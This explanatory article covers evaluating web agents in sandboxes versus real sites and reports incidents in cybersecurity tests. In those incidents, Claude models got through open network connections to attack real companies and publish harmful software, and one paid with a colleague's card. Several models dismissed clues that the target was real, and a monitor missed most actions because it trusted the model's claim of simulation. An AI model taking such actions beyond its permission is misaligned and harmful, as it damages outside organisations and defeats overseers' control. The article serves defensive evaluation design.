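For GPT-5.4, the judge and the person did not agree on a single success, although they gave the same verdict on 85% of the runs. One passed 10 runs (6.5%) and the other passed 13 (8.5%), and they disagreed on 23, which is possible only if they never passed the same run. The judge, the person or the published figures must be badly wrong for this agent.

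For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic gives 47 successes in common, so its score is much more trustworthy. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but it marked slightly fewer runs as successful than the person did, so there is no sign that it favoured its own runs.

Zhang and colleagues say that their newer scores are stable, with two runs of the same model differing by no more than 2 points, which would be impressive for a live benchmark. But their example for others to reproduce is a model that passed only 3 of 129 tasks, and a score that close to zero has little room to vary. Even if the scores are stable, researchers still have to choose a marking rule, and switching between the lenient and strict rules changes Opus 4.7's score by 20 points, more than GPT-5 lost between the WebChoreArena sandbox and real sites.

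### How agents stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the best agents had nearly perfect scores on some browser tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The company tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to rank the top models by how well they use a browser. It also describes other public browser benchmarks as nearly saturated.

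Scores are much lower on some other recent tests:

| Test | Where the agent works | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' office tasks | Web versions of office programs | 98% |
| WebArena-Pro | Self-hosted sites | 62.3% |
| *EverydayBench* | Live web | 54.5% |

*EverydayBench* (2026) has 77 tasks, each with success criteria that people wrote in advance but no single correct answer. The best of 23 agent configurations scored 54.5%, with a standard error of about 5.7 points, so its score isn't clearly different from the top WebArena-Pro score. Both are far below the score on the office tasks. The kind of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the site is real.

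The reasons for failure have changed as well. The best agents in *EverydayBench* lost most of their points on research, where their most common fault was claiming more than the cited web page supported. On the office tasks, agents lost points mainly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as finished anyway. A sandbox could test for either fault without a real website. For example, a tester could save the web pages an agent cites and check whether they support its claims.

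Benchmark scores of 98% are also of very little use for ranking agents, because two agents that both complete nearly every sandbox task might still perform very differently on real sites.

### Using a few live runs to correct a sandbox

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* argues that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence and neither can replace the other. A sandbox makes it easiest to test two models under the same conditions. Someone comparing complete agents may instead want the live web's variability, as long as both agents have the same kinds of tasks, site access, scoring and budget. To study robustness, a tester should keep the agent fixed and deliberately vary the environment. The paper recommends reporting the environment with every result.

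This is a sensible division, but a company deciding whether to release a shopping agent wants an answer about real shops, and live runs are slow and expensive. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robotics method called SureSim, which combines many simulated attempts with a few real ones. A simple version for websites would be:

```
estimate  =  sandbox score on all tasks
             + average of (live result − sandbox result)
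               on tasks tried in both places
```

Suppose an agent completes 60% of 1,000 sandbox tasks. The tester also runs 50 of those tasks on real sites, where the agent completes 22, compared with 30 of the same 50 in the sandbox. The difference is −8/50, or −16 percentage points, so the tester corrects the 60% to an estimate of 44% for real sites.

The 50 live runs alone would also give 44%. The sandbox runs are useful only if they make the estimate more precise, and that depends on how often the same task has the same result in both places:

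| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Live runs alone | 7.0 points |
| Both, if 10 of the 50 tasks have different results | 6.1 points |
| Both, if 20 of the 50 tasks have different results | 8.8 points |

With 20 mismatches, this simple method is worse than ignoring the sandbox. Similarly, adding simulated attempts didn't improve SureSim's precision when they were poor predictors of the real ones.

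To learn how well sandbox results predict a web agent's behaviour on real websites, a tester needs to run the same tasks in both settings and record which ones succeed in each. Comparing overall scores isn't enough. The 70 real-site chores in *WebChoreArena* can't be used for this because they have no matching tasks in the sandbox. A tester could make the comparison with a self-hosted copy of a real shop, if the shop's owner allowed the same tasks on both the copy and the real site.

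## What happens when the sandbox is not sealed?

A tester can tell an agent that it is in a simulation with no internet access, or can set up the network so that requests to outside addresses fail. Only the network setting limits what the agent's actions can do. In the formal loop, it helps determine the transition function T, while the statement about the simulation is part of the instruction i. If the tester includes that statement but leaves the network open, the agent can place a real order or send a real message while having reason to think that it is only simulated.

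The main documented failures happened in cybersecurity tests, not browsing tests. The agents had instructions to break into invented companies' computers, and some broke into real ones. A shopping agent has no such instructions, so these cases are poor evidence of how often it would do harm. The lesson about isolation still applies, because an open connection is a fault in the network and doesn't depend on the task. A web agent can use one without special skill, since a browser fetches whatever address it receives.

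*WebChallenger* (2026) describes a harmless version of the problem. WebArena's tasks mention Reddit by name, but its copy of the forum has a local address. Models often treated the local address as the wrong site and tried to open the real Reddit. The paper's software now swaps the addresses in both directions, so the model reads and writes Reddit's address while the browser stays on the copy. It does this for seven sites. Any other address presumably reaches the browser unchanged, and then only a network block would stop the request.

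### Seven runs that reached real organisations

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. In each of the six, a Claude model had to find a secret piece of text on an invented company's computers. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. A correction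 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* says that the models had not "escaped", because the connection was already there.

In one incident, the agents gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, the agent published harmful software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

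Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that an agent will misuse an open connection, because the 141,006 are runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained access, whether or not it did. The search also missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which raised the count from six runs to seven. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

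Anthropic wasn't the only company with this problem. IBM describes a similar misconfiguration in a test that Irregular was running for Meta.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its intended limits. Factors other than a false statement about the network can therefore lead an agent to act against outsiders.

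### How three models treated signs that the target was real

The invented company in Claude Opus 4.7's task had nearly the same name as a real one. The model found the real company's website and carried on. In its reasoning, the model described the site as real but also as part of the exercise, because the name matched and it could reach the site over the network.

Anthropic later returned to saved points in this run, edited what the model had in front of it, and let it continue. The table shows how often it then acted against the real company:

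| What the researchers added | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none, presumably because the model had already accepted that.

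Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then returned to the view, or at least the claim, that the internet was simulated, and went ahead. To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1%.

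Stronger clues changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, these clues raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful route about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

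The third model, an internal research model, went looking for its assigned target after the test software shut that target down after 24 hours. The model checked whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside company's system. It later recognised a real company's name, declared the target out of bounds and ended the attack.

Anthropic warned in July against using these incidents to rank the models. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The research model, which was the newest, was the one that stopped, but it may have done so by luck. In replays published in September, researchers restarted it at the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

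In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it from ending the task. It went on to break into an outside system, which it treated in its reasoning as part of the exercise, and tried to stop seven more times during the run.

### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had acted on false information that the testers gave them.

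By September, Anthropic had changed its view and found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it had written.

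The July account is still right about how the agents reached outsiders, and Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. But a false prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it described as real, or why Mythos 5 dismissed clues that copies of it could interpret correctly. The replays are limited because they begin in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, and because language models graded most of the results. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

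According to the September report, in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was fake. Most of these episodes came from certain computer-use tasks, some of which had a fault that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

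The model was right about the sandbox, and nobody lost money. But an agent with this habit could mistake a real shop for a mock one. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. It did not find that the behaviour became more common during training, so training doesn't appear to have rewarded it consistently.

### Rules that follow from the failures

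Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out precautions for anyone running its cybersecurity tests. Each precaution addresses something that went wrong, and most would also suit a mock shop.

A sandbox should block outside connections by default. The incidents in Anthropic's tests required an open connection, and AISI now requires testers to justify each decision to grant one. Anthropic's guidance permits only the connection to the model itself. Many tasks can still run under this restriction. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers examined the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on desktop computers, and all agreed that 295 don't require a live public service.

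Every exception needs care, because an agent can misuse a service that it has permission to reach. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of allowed destinations doesn't prevent this misuse. None of the eight set-ups the paper compares, including its own, prevents it completely.

The tester should also verify the block before each run. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. In a simple check, a program inside the sandbox requests an outside page, and the run starts only if the request fails. Every machine in the test needs this check. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so testing only the agent's own machine could have missed the connection. In a shopping test, the tester has to check both the machine that runs the browser and the one that hosts the shop.

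Invented organisations shouldn't share a name with real ones, as the company in Opus 4.7's task did. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a framework from Alibaba in which agents rebuild existing software, avoids this in 44 of its 50 web tasks by using invented sites whose addresses end in ".example". Internet standards reserve that ending so that no real site can have it.

The prompt should state which sites and actions are permitted. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this. Anthropic recommends wording each limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, which would make the claim false.

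Instructions can't replace the block, though. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers reminded it of its permitted targets immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A web agent may take dozens of actions after reading its instructions.

The task should be possible, and the agent should have a way to end it. The research model kept searching after its target went offline, and the early Opus 4.6 couldn't quit when it tried. In another set of replays, the researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was offline.

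Finally, someone or something has to watch the logs while the test runs. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough to intervene, but the January incident was not discovered until August. AISI had no system for watching the test itself. Its general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic three days after its agents' unsanctioned actions began, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour.

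The logs should include network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

### What each substitute leaves exposed

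The four substitutes for the live web don't need these precautions equally:

| Substitute | What could still reach the outside | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data feeds | Search or code tools supplied with the model | Switch the tools off |
| Simulator models | Real tools available to the agent or the simulator | Give neither of them any |
| Recorded pages | Live images, adverts and scripts that a saved page requests | Open the pages offline, or send the model only their text |
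| Self-hosted sites | Links, typed addresses and the site's own server | Block outside connections on every machine |

In a data-only test, the agent's choice is a line of text that no software carries out, so any contact with the live web comes from extra tools. A block on the tester's own network can't stop a search tool that runs on the model provider's computers, which is a good reason to switch off built-in web search, as WebArena-Pro did.

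A simulator model lets testers study behaviour that would be too dangerous to allow on a working network. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in faulty environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simulation where another language model wrote the response to each of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, but no real system was involved.

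The company also used simulation to recreate the conditions of its incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so it is hard to tell what the same models would do on a site they believed was real.

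Recorded pages are safe as text, but a browser that opens one may still request pictures or tracking scripts from the original companies' servers. These requests are unlikely to do much harm, but they mean the test isn't sealed.

Self-hosted sites are the most exposed of the four, because they combine a working browser with an agent that chooses where to go. REAL's replicas are on the public internet, so a tester can't block all outside connections and has to allow only the replicas' addresses. Even that isn't possible on live sites. ClawBench blocks the final submission, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that browsing still has side effects.
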